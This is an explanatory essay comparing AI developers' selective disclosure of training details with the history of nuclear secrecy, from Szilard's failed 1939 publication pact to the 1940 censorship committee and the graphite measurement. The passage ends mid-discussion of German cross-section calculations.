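# Selective disclosure in nuclear history as a precedent for AI training transparency

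## What do AI developers withhold about training, and why compare it with nuclear secrets?

Selective disclosure means deliberately publishing some facts about a dangerous technology while withholding others. Nuclear technology has the longest record of this practice. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues not to publish results on uranium. In August 1945, within a week of bombing Hiroshima, the United States government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the atomic bomb. A year later Congress passed a law that made nearly all information on nuclear weapons secret by default.

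Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now face a similar choice. They publish a great deal about what their models can do but not much about how they made them. At least one has defended this silence partly on safety grounds, a reason that a physicist in 1940 would have recognized. How far the nuclear precedent applies to AI depends on what the secrets are.

### What a developer could publish

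An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training. The computer predicts the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the numbers slightly, repeating this over trillions of fragments. Later stages reward the model for answers that people or other programs grade highly. Training details are the facts about how a developer did all this, and the same fact can be very useful to one reader and almost useless to another.

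| Training detail | What a rival learns | What a regulator learns | What a citizen learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (total arithmetic operations) | The scale to match | Whether the model crosses a legal threshold | Roughly how big the project was |
| Hardware | Which chips to buy, and how many | Where the training took place and on whose machines | Part of the bill in power and water |
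| Data | Which sources are worth buying or generating | Whether the company respected copyright and privacy law | Whether their own writing or chats went in |
| Size (number of parameters) | What the model costs to run | A check on the compute figure | Little |
| Architecture | Design choices to copy | Little, without expert staff | Almost nothing |
| Methods | Which experiments worked | What behavior the training rewarded | What the company was aiming for |
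| Cost | How much money to raise | How few firms can compete | The same |

A rival developer would probably most want the training methods, while a novelist who suspects that a company copied her books wants the data. Lawmakers have settled on compute, mostly because a single number is easy to write into a statute, though compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

These facts also give one another away. In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, the usual rule of thumb for language models is

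compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. Each parameter costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, whenever the model reads a token, and the adjustment that follows costs about twice as much again. Meta published both the size of its Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters) and the volume of its data (about 15.6 trillion tokens). Multiplying gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that Epoch AI lists. A developer who publishes any two of the three numbers has in effect published the third.

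### The refusal of 2023

When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the number of parameters, the mix of data and the compute. During the staged release of GPT-2 the year before, it had held back the model but still explained how it worked. OpenAI stopped providing this level of detail with GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a Transformer (the standard design for language models), trained on text from public and licensed sources and later refined using human feedback. OpenAI gave no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

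That sentence gives two different reasons for withholding facts, but readers couldn't tell which reason applied to which fact. A commercial secret loses its value once competitors catch up, whereas a fact that would help someone build something dangerous might need to be withheld for longer, though perhaps not if everyone capable of using it already knows it. OpenAI added that it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

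One graph in the report is a particularly good example of selective disclosure. OpenAI wanted to show that it could predict GPT-4's performance before training finished, by extrapolating from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction was very accurate, which showed other researchers that the technique worked at this scale. But the horizontal axis gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see the shape of the curve but not how much compute OpenAI used.

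### How much is public in late 2026

The most systematic measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academics score companies each year on 100 points of disclosure. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), graded 13 developers. Their average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before and only slightly above the 37 of 2023.

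The drop is partly due to changes in the test and in how many companies took part. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new, only nine carried over unchanged, and the team deliberately made several stricter. Seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 in 2024, and companies that do so score considerably higher. But some of the drop reflects a real decline in disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

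Thirty-four of the indicators concern what went into a model. Twenty of those cover data, including where it came from, what the company paid for it, how much there was, which languages it was in, and how the workers who wrote or labeled it were treated. Nine more cover compute and its environmental impact. The median company scored six out of 34. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored three or less, and Mistral and Midjourney scored zero. The only input that most companies disclose is who supplied their computing power, which they lose little by revealing. Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), also lists six developers, including Google and OpenAI, that scored zero for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture.

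IBM is the exception. Its total of 95 is possible only with full marks on inputs, so a company can publish all of this and stay in business. This is weaker evidence about frontier developers than it looks, because IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which like to know what they are buying, and its model was not among the most capable of the year. No frontier developer has yet scored 34 out of 34 on inputs.

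Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but the download reveals its size and architecture, not the data or experiments behind them. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release their weights and score 32 and 26 overall. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) counts sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the description of training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centered AI, also found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code.

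### What outsiders can still work out

Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much computation went into training a model even when the developer has not published the figure. If the developer has disclosed its hardware and training time, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, by their top speed, and by the fraction of that speed that real training achieves, typically 30 to 50 percent. OpenAI once mentioned that training an image model took roughly as much work as a single V100 chip does in 2,500 days. At 30 percent of the chip's top speed of 125 trillion operations a second, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

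When it has less information, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. For models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method fails for "reasoning" models, which spend extra compute while answering, so a good score no longer implies a large training run. For that reason, Epoch's list of the largest models, last filled in around mid-2025, has no figures for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ rests on secondhand reports of hardware and duration. Epoch's methods page uses this estimate as its example of a speculative one, a label that allows for an error of about thirtyfold in either direction.

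Outsiders can estimate a company's total computing power more easily than the computing power used to train a single model, because data centers are large, draw a lot of electricity and leave traces in financial filings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its capacity over time, reporting 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 to 2.5 million chips, because nobody outside Google knows how much of the company's computing power goes to DeepMind.

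If a nonprofit can estimate training compute to within a factor of a few from limited public information, a competitor with its own training runs can presumably do better. Secrecy about compute therefore probably hurts the public more than it hurts rivals. Data and methods are different, because outsiders can't tell from a power station which books a company used or which training techniques worked.

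### What the law extracts

Four laws bear on this, one of them not yet in force, and they do less for the public than their reputation suggests.

The European Union's AI Act requires the most disclosure. Since August 2025, a company that brings a new general-purpose model to the European market has had to publish a summary of its training content, using an official template that covers the main datasets and the web domains the company scraped most heavily. It must also keep a technical file on the model's architecture, parameter count, methods, data origin, compute, training time and energy, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The office must keep the file confidential. Developers of models above the Act's threshold for "systemic risks", which Epoch AI gives as 10²⁵ operations, must also notify the European Commission and provide it with risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.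 Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start fining companies for breaching these duties in August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on sale before August 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers safety plans and accidents. It applies to developers who have used more than 10²⁶ operations on a model, with heavier duties for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The large ones must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't require companies to publish their compute, parameter counts or methods. A company may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if it describes what kind of information it removed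 and why, and keeps the full text for five years. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a general summary of their training datasets.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Officials in Brussels can therefore obtain nearly all the information listed in the table above, while citizens on either side of the Atlantic get a summary of the training data. None of these laws gives the public a right to know a frontier model's size, compute or methods.

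### Fission, and why the material was the hard part

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, and found traces of barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that a neutron had split the uranium nucleus in two, a process called fission. Each split releases some fifty million times as much energy as burning one carbon atom, and frees two or three neutrons.

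Those neutrons can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, in a chain reaction. If each split causes *k* more on average, one split becomes *kⁿ* after *n* rounds. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, runs steadily if *k* is exactly 1, as in a power reactor, and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1.

Natural uranium does not sustain a chain reaction by itself. More than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which splits easily, especially when struck by a slow neutron. A reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons through collisions. A good moderator must do this without absorbing many of them, and in 1940 finding out which materials would work took careful measurement.

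A bomb needs far more concentrated material, and there were two ways to get it. One was to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. Chemistry is nearly useless for this because the two behave almost identically, so a plant has to exploit their weight difference of about one percent over and over. The other way was to build a reactor, in which some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it, though the fuel they extract it from is dangerously radioactive.

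Both routes required factories on a scale that few countries could afford during a war. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, spent roughly $1.9 billion through 1945. More than four-fifths of that went to the plants at Oak Ridge (uranium) and Hanford (plutonium), and about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons.

When fissile material is the bottleneck, explaining the principle of a bomb helps a rival less than one might fear. But a rival who learns which of several very expensive ways to produce the material succeeded can skip the others. AI development has a similar cost structure. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this went to the final training runs of models it released. Much of the rest went to finding out what works, and Epoch AI reports the same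 pattern at other AI labs. A competitor who knew the answers in advance could get the same result for a fraction of the money. This is a reasonable argument for keeping methods secret, but it does little to justify withholding a parameter count.

### Who makes the comparison

Many people compare AI with nuclear technology, for largely unrelated purposes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about AI. Some look at the first years after the discovery of fission, some at deterrence and arms races, some at international bodies, and a newer group at the safety rules for nuclear power stations. Company leaders also use the analogy. OpenAI's founders proposed an international agency for AI modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Others compare advanced chips to uranium and plutonium, as the scarce physical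 ingredient that governments could track.

Critics of the comparison usually object that AI is software with many civilian uses, mostly in private hands, while a bomb is only a weapon. Hatz answers that much of this literature does not depend on the two being alike. Writers borrow vocabulary from nuclear strategy, study failures to learn what to avoid, or cite radical proposals from the 1940s to show that serious people once considered such things. This is a fair answer, but it works less well for claims about secrecy. Someone who argues that withholding facts slowed the bomb, and will therefore slow dangerous AI, needs the two cases to be alike in the relevant way.

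Researchers disagree about secrecy. According to Hatz, Katja Grace examined Szilard's efforts and judged their success limited or ambiguous. Toby Ord was more skeptical, because Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its security. He doubts that an AI project could keep its key ideas secret long enough to do its safety work at the end. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that secrecy can itself cause harm by undermining deliberation within secretive organizations and destroying the trust needed for cooperation.

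People can want AI developers to show governments more of their work while guarding it more closely from others. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask both what view governments should have into private AI development and how companies can better protect their algorithmic secrets. The two aims are harder to reconcile in their scenario of rival states holding each other back by threats of sabotage, where security has to keep out terrorists but be weak enough for governments to watch each other's progress.

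Each episode in the nuclear record, from Szilard's letters onward, therefore calls for two questions, because "was it right to publish?" is too blunt. The first is what disclosure let citizens, legislators or courts find out, judge or change that they could not before. The second is how much time or money it saved a rival, given what that rival already knew or would soon have found out alone.

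## Why did the attempt to stop fission papers fail in 1939?

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin when Hitler came to power, began worrying about secrecy about five years before anyone discovered fission. In London in 1933 he realized that an element that gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. He didn't know of any such element, but in 1934 he applied for a British patent anyway. He persuaded the government to keep it secret, warning officials of explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), calls a patent the only way a scientist could then restrict how others used his work.

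In 1935 Szilard proposed a broader plan to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share results in the dangerous area only with one another. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind. They also suspected he wanted the patent for money, and they disliked secrecy on principle because they thought science went wrong without open criticism. On December 21, 1938, Szilard himself wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. He heard about fission a few weeks later and hurriedly canceled the withdrawal.

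### "Nuts!"

By then Szilard was in New York without a job. He expected uranium to release neutrons when it split. In a draft memoir headed *Book 1960*, he recalled wanting to test this as fast as possible and, at the same time, to get the American, English and French laboratories that might try the same experiment to keep a positive result among their three countries.

Szilard started with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who had just fled Fascist Italy. Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, took him the message, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi answered that 10 percent is not remote if you may die of it. Szilard tells the story in his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, and his explanation of the disagreement seems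 fair. Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

Fission itself was already public. Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had announced the discovery at a conference in Washington on January 26. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the notebook of John Dunning, also at Columbia, who wrote on January 27 that his group had "agreed to keep it rigorously quiet." On January 28 the discovery was on the front page of a Washington newspaper. Szilard could still hope to keep secret whether each split released neutrons, and how many.

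### A letter that asked for nothing

The other person likely to find out was Frédéric Joliot, a Nobel laureate in Paris. Szilard already suspected him of hiding something, because a secretary at Columbia had accidentally opened a telegram from Joliot's colleague Hans Halban that contained the words "Joliot's experiments secret." But Joliot had not yet started working on fission when the telegram's recipient left Paris, and nobody knows what Halban meant.

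On February 2, 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot in Paris that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction would be possible. This might lead to bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments." He made no request, but said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication and that he would send a cable if they took definite steps.

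Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission and asked Joliot to help a refugee scientist, but did not mention secrecy. Anyone who read both letters would have concluded that Szilard spoke only for himself and that Columbia was a competitor.

### About two neutrons

Measuring the neutrons released by fission was difficult because splitting uranium also takes neutrons, and the few new ones are easily lost among them. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend, rented a gram of radium, and used it with a block of beryllium to make a source of slow neutrons, so any fast neutrons had to come from the uranium. On March 3, after one afternoon's work, he and Walter Zinn saw them. Szilard later wrote that he knew then that "the world was headed for trouble." Fermi's group got the same result by a different method.

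The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission. (The true figure is about 2.5.) Whether that was enough depended on how many neutrons escaped or were absorbed without splitting anything. If *ν* is the number released per fission and *f* is the fraction that go on to split another nucleus, then the multiplication factor *k* from the previous section is

*k* = *ν* × *f*

If each fission releases two neutrons, half of them must cause another fission for *k* to reach 1 and the reaction to keep going. With 2.5 neutrons, 40 percent is enough, and with 3.5, only 29 percent. A physicist deciding whether to warn his government would therefore care a lot about the exact number, which was harder to measure than whether fission released neutrons at all.

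German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia on March 15, and the next day the Columbia groups sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Three days later, Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller, a Hungarian refugee like Szilard, met in Washington to decide whether to hold the papers back. Szilard and Teller were in favor of holding them back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said that "after all this is a democracy" and that he would abide by the majority. The two-to-one vote was the only one anyone took.

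The agreement lasted until the three heard that Joliot, Halban and Lew Kowarski had reported neutrons from fission in *Nature*. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lew Kowarski's Interview*, recorded in 1964, Kowarski put the first French result eight days ahead of Fermi's. Fermi now said there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons, and that if Columbia kept withholding its results, Joliot would have to agree to withhold his, since Columbia could read his results and he couldn't read theirs. This assumed that Joliot needed Columbia's data more than he wanted credit for his own. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who did not decide right away.

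### How the scheme was meant to work

Szilard's friends acted without waiting for him. One of them, the Austrian émigré Victor Weisskopf, knew Halban well, so he signed a cable to Paris on March 31 setting out the plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, which would fix the date of each discovery. The journals would delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, the physicists would send manuscripts to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

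This scheme improved on the 1935 plan by letting scientists prove they were first without publishing their results. Scientists publish partly for that proof and partly to inform others. But a dated manuscript held by a journal only helps settle a later dispute, and does much less for a laboratory director who needs to impress a ministry this year. The cable also left open who would decide when publication had become safe, which could have caused trouble if the scheme had lasted long enough.

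The attempt went surprisingly well at first. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised their support, and the organizers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Merle Tuve's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to hold back future papers. The most useful recruit was probably John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review*. He saw nearly every important American physics paper, so he could put anyone interested in fission neutrons in touch with Szilard's circle.

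Bohr went along with the attempt, though he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion and thought that military experts would learn of any important result anyway. He drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing, but apparently did not mail it right away. In mid-April, according to Badash et al., he told colleagues at Princeton that making a bomb would "take the entire efforts of a country." He was right that it would be enormously expensive, but he underestimated how much a country at war would spend.

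### The French refusal

Joliot, Halban and Kowarski answered on about April 5, having received Szilard's letter but not the cable he had promised. They said the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because they had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press on February 24 about work by Richard Roberts in Tuve's group. Szilard cabled back that Roberts had found something different, delayed neutrons, which the fragments of the split nucleus give off seconds later and which Szilard considered harmless. Roberts's group had since agreed to cooperate, and Szilard asked whether the French would delay their papers too. Joliot replied, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now." These last cables were sent between April 5 and April 7, though accounts differ by a day or so.

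The complaint about the missing cable was justified. Kowarski later testified that the team published the March note because, after weeks of silence, they assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. But that can't explain why they refused in April, when they had a detailed proposal.

Science Service made a consequential mistake on March 16 when it described the French discovery as a "confirmation" of what Roberts had announced in February, although he had seen a different effect. In Paris it looked as though the Americans had both leaked the secret and taken the credit. Szilard's correction should have settled this, but it carried less weight because a cable he had promised had never arrived. Joliot made a better argument that the secret was already out in his letter of April 19, where he pointed out that journals and newspapers in several countries had explained what fission might mean for energy.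 He was right about the coverage, but it didn't tell readers how many neutrons fission released, even if they learned from it that a chain reaction might be possible.

Joliot also had reason to fear being beaten to a discovery. *Spencer Weart's Interview* (2018), for the same museum, describes how Joliot and his wife, Irène Joliot-Curie, had twice seen strange results that other people then explained, and so missed discovering both the neutron and the positron. When Joliot demonstrated fission by a new method in January 1939, he immediately told Kowarski that someone else must already have done it, and someone had, about two weeks earlier. He therefore expected competitors, and his team could hardly believe that every laboratory would honor an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. Weart, a historian, thinks they might have taken the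 proposal more seriously if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American. He also finds that the only other place doing similar experiments on fission neutrons at the time was Columbia, which was offering to stop publishing.

The French also had a financial reason to publish. They wanted to develop nuclear power and expected that funds would be harder to get if others published first, and Szilard's scheme offered them nothing in return for waiting. This reason was self-interested but real. It was also the easiest to fix for anyone with a budget, but Szilard was living on borrowed money.

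The French team's doubts about a bomb were reasonable on the evidence of April 1939. They pictured a bomb made from many tons of natural uranium, which would never have worked. Nobody had yet thought seriously about separating enough uranium-235, and plutonium was still undiscovered. But this showed only that nobody knew a practical route yet, and within about a year physicists in Britain and America had found two. Since a paper can't be withdrawn once people have read it, the French needed to be confident about what others would discover later, and they had no good basis for that.

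Finally, they doubted that papers circulating in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. Joliot wrote on April 19 that he agreed with a pact in principle, but that it would have to include every laboratory able to work on the problem. Taken literally, this would have meant inviting the Germans, whom Szilard wanted to exclude. If Joliot meant only that a partial pact would leak, his concern was reasonable, but nobody tested it in 1939.

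### Six groups and one defector

After the refusal, Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia told the *Physical Review* to print. According to Szilard, Pegram was also acting on a misunderstanding. Szilard had told the physicist Maurice Goldhaber, at the University of Illinois, about the Columbia results under a pledge of secrecy. The scheme depended on this kind of private exchange. When Rabi visited Illinois, Goldhaber talked to him about the results only because Rabi was part of the Columbia group, but Rabi concluded that the news was already out.

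It is tempting to explain the failure by numbers alone. Suppose a secret depends on six groups, and each keeps silent with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the chance that all six keep silent is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

so a pact of quite reliable people fails almost half the time. To get the chance of success up to 90 percent, each group would have to be about 98.3 percent reliable.

However, the groups in 1939 were influencing one another's decisions. Fermi had agreed to wait, but he changed his mind because Joliot published. Joliot refused partly because he believed that Roberts had published. Pegram gave up after Joliot refused. In a letter asking the physicist Paul Dirac for his support in Britain, Wigner warned that American scientists were willing to cooperate but might lose out if they were the only ones. Nearly everyone was willing to keep quiet if the others did, and Szilard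 was unusual in wanting to do so regardless.

If each of the six groups is still 90 percent reliable but their choices can be linked in any way, the chance that all six stay silent can be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. It is 40 percent if no two groups ever publish on the same occasion, because the six 10 percent risks then add up to 60 percent, and 90 percent if they all publish on the same occasions. Linked choices can therefore make a pact more likely to hold, provided that each group can see that the others are staying silent.

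They also make a single failure much more damaging. If the six groups decided independently, exactly one would publish about 35 percent of the time, and the other five would withhold their results. In 1939 one paper was enough to free everyone else to publish. A false report could do the same harm, as the Science Service story and Rabi's trip to Illinois showed. Silence is hard to verify from a distance. Joliot had no way to check that Columbia's papers were still being held in an editor's office, and Fermi, whose word might have persuaded him, had written to him without mentioning secrecy.

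### What the papers set off

Columbia's papers came out on April 15. On April 7, the French had sent *Nature* their own estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, which appeared on April 22. This estimate was too high and made a chain reaction look considerably easier than it is.

Germany reacted within days. On April 24 Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, physical chemists in Hamburg, wrote to the War Office about a possible explosive. Georg Joos, a physicist in Göttingen, separately alerted the Reich Ministry of Education. Badash and colleagues attribute both approaches to the French paper. On April 29 the education ministry's experts met and decided to secure all the uranium in the country. When war broke out in September, Germany was the only major power with a military office devoted entirely to fission.

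In Britain the paper alarmed George Thomson of Imperial College London, and by April 26 a minister was asking the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain whatever uranium the Belgians had. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Igor Tamm reportedly told students that the discovery meant a bomb could destroy a whole city, but Weart says only that the French work may have helped to start research there.

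Weart writes that Szilard's effort "failed disastrously." The dates strongly suggest that publication started the German program when it did, but silence seems more likely to have delayed it by months than by years. Szilard's own experiment had taken an afternoon once he had the equipment, and German physicists were capable of repeating it. In June Siegfried Flügge, at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry in Berlin, published a review of fission research describing the possibility of an exceedingly violent explosion. The French paper also alerted the British, whose work later revived a faltering American project. But under Szilard's scheme British laboratories would have received the manuscripts privately, so they would probably have been warned anyway.

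The public learned something from this openness. When the American Physical Society met in Washington at the end of April, Bohr and others argued about chain reactions in front of reporters, and one newspaper headline described them debating whether experiments would blow up two miles of the landscape. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that atomic weapons were conceivable, but they found no record of anyone at the meeting raising a moral objection. Citizens could read about the danger, but few people, including physicists, treated it as something to decide about. Under Szilard's scheme, the public would have learned less and a few dozen scientists would have made the decision.

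Szilard did not give up. In July he wrote to Joliot that, as far as he could see, the really dangerous questions had not yet come up. If they did, he thought it might still be possible to stop some publications and set up "a sort of second line of defense."

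## Did the censorship of 1940 hold back Germany's bomb project?

Szilard's "second line of defense" took about a year to set up. When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Germany, Britain and France stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and its journals kept printing nearly everything, so German physicists could read American results without publishing their own.

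Szilard wanted the government to close this gap. He and Albert Einstein had helped bring about a federal committee on uranium, under Lyman Briggs, and Szilard took it a new version of his scheme. Young physicists who didn't publish would give up the chance to make a name for themselves, so Szilard proposed a special fund to supplement their salaries. The committee did almost nothing. At one of its rare meetings, on April 27, 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen, an observer, suggested that the scientists impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary. According to Weart, Szilard got no other answer.

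### Four papers

Szilard had started by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he finished a long set of reactor calculations and concluded that there was a strong chance of making one work. He sent the paper to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor not to print it until further notice. In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who had worked with Fermi on fission from the beginning, to hold back a doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, which was already in proof. The special fund meant for people in Anderson's position did not exist.

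The third result was Anderson and Fermi's measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. They made it because graphite, a form of carbon, seemed to be the only practical moderator, and they found that it absorbed very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi, as Szilard remembered it, "really lost his temper." But Pegram, who had let the 1939 papers go to print, had second thoughts and asked Fermi to keep this result secret, and Fermi did. Fermi later described the episode as less contentious. In a passage quoted in *Fermi at Los Alamos and the early Britain's way to nuclear energy* (Esposito, 2008), he recalled that he, Szilard, Zinn and Anderson had "agreed privately to delay further publications."

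The fourth paper came from outside Columbia. In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a manuscript called "Atomic Energy from U238." He predicted that a reactor would turn uranium-238, in a few steps, into an element nobody had yet made, now called plutonium, and that this element would also undergo fission. Turner was thinking about energy and did not realize that he had described what Weart considers the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard wrote back that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not exist, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

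### The letter nobody stopped

On June 15, 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, reporting that they had produced element 93, later called neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step in the sequence Turner had just agreed to hide. McMillan and Abelson worked on new elements, and it had not occurred to them that their result had anything to do with fission, so they weren't defying anyone by publishing it.

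Physicists as far away as Britain protested the letter. It had shown that self-censorship can fail even when authors mean well, because they can only withhold what they recognize as dangerous. Turner had needed Szilard to point out the danger to him. Someone who knew the whole subject well enough to see how the papers fitted together had to read them all before publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already arranging this. Long conversations with Szilard and Wigner had convinced him that secrecy was needed. He had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences, and around the beginning of June he argued for censorship at a committee meeting there. Some members were skeptical, but the council set up a committee on publications and made Breit chairman of its uranium subcommittee. He began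 writing to journal editors at once, on his own initiative.

Under Breit's plan, editors would send any paper related to fission to the subcommittee before printing it. The members circulated papers by mail for comment, then released the harmless ones and sent the sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers. Breit said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks his committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, although it had no legal power and the government took no part in it.

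### Why it worked this time

Breit's plan was very close to the one Weisskopf had cabled to Paris in March 1939, including the dated manuscripts and private circulation. But the circumstances had changed. Germany was defeating France as Breit wrote his letters. Ernest Lawrence, who headed the Berkeley laboratory that the neptunium letter had come from, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis."

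The request also carried more authority than it had in 1939, because it now came from a committee of the country's main scientific academy. An editor who complied could say that he was following a recognized procedure. The promise about dates was not new, but it was more believable from a body that seemed likely to still exist in five years.

Censorship also required the cooperation of fewer groups by then, which probably mattered as much as either of these. The 1939 pact had depended on laboratories in four countries. By June 1940 the British and Germans were already silent and the French team was fleeing. American journals were the main gap left in the West, and a dozen or so letters could reach the people who ran them. A physicist in California could now hold back a paper without worrying that the Paris team would publish the same result the next week.

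A few scientists decided by mail what everyone else could read on the subject, and no legislator or court reviewed their decisions. Nobody consulted the public, and hardly anyone outside physics could have known that a decision was being made.

### The case for the carbon figure

The usual argument that censorship slowed Germany's bomb project rests on Fermi's carbon measurement. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, calls the paper reporting it probably the most important of those withheld. German scientists made similar measurements, got a wrong answer and concluded that graphite was a poor moderator. They turned to heavy water, a rare form of water in which the hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. When the war began, only one plant in the world, in Norway, produced it, at about 20 liters a year. The plant later expanded, but Quist writes that the Germans never had enough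 heavy water for their key experiments. He thinks their program might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result.

Weart goes further and suggests that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. He adds that the secrecy affected other countries too. Soviet physicists also did not take carbon seriously at first. The French team escaped to England still committed to heavy water, and the British followed their lead. The censorship therefore misled an ally as well, which its admirers seldom consider.

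This argument is attractive because it ties one specific number, which one group withheld and another mismeasured, to a decision that did hamper the German project. It holds only if the Germans rejected graphite because of the wrong number, the right number could have changed their minds, and they could have obtained graphite good enough to use.

### What Bothe measured

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025), in *Myths of nuclear graphite in World War II, with original translations*, deny that an experimental blunder explains the decision. Using a method they call document-based nuclear archaeology, they collected the wartime reports of both programs, translated the German ones, and reworked the old measurements with modern values to see what each side could have known.

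Physicists express how readily a nucleus absorbs a neutron as a cross section, as though the nucleus were a target with a certain area. For carbon the convenient unit is the millibarn, and a lower value is better for a reactor. In December 1939 Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, assumed a value of 3 millibarns. In April 1940 his colleague Karl-Heinz Höcker calculated that a graphite reactor would stop multiplying neutrons if carbon's cross section reached 7.8 millibarns. The same month, Anderson and Fermi at Columbia measured the cross section as 3 millibarns.

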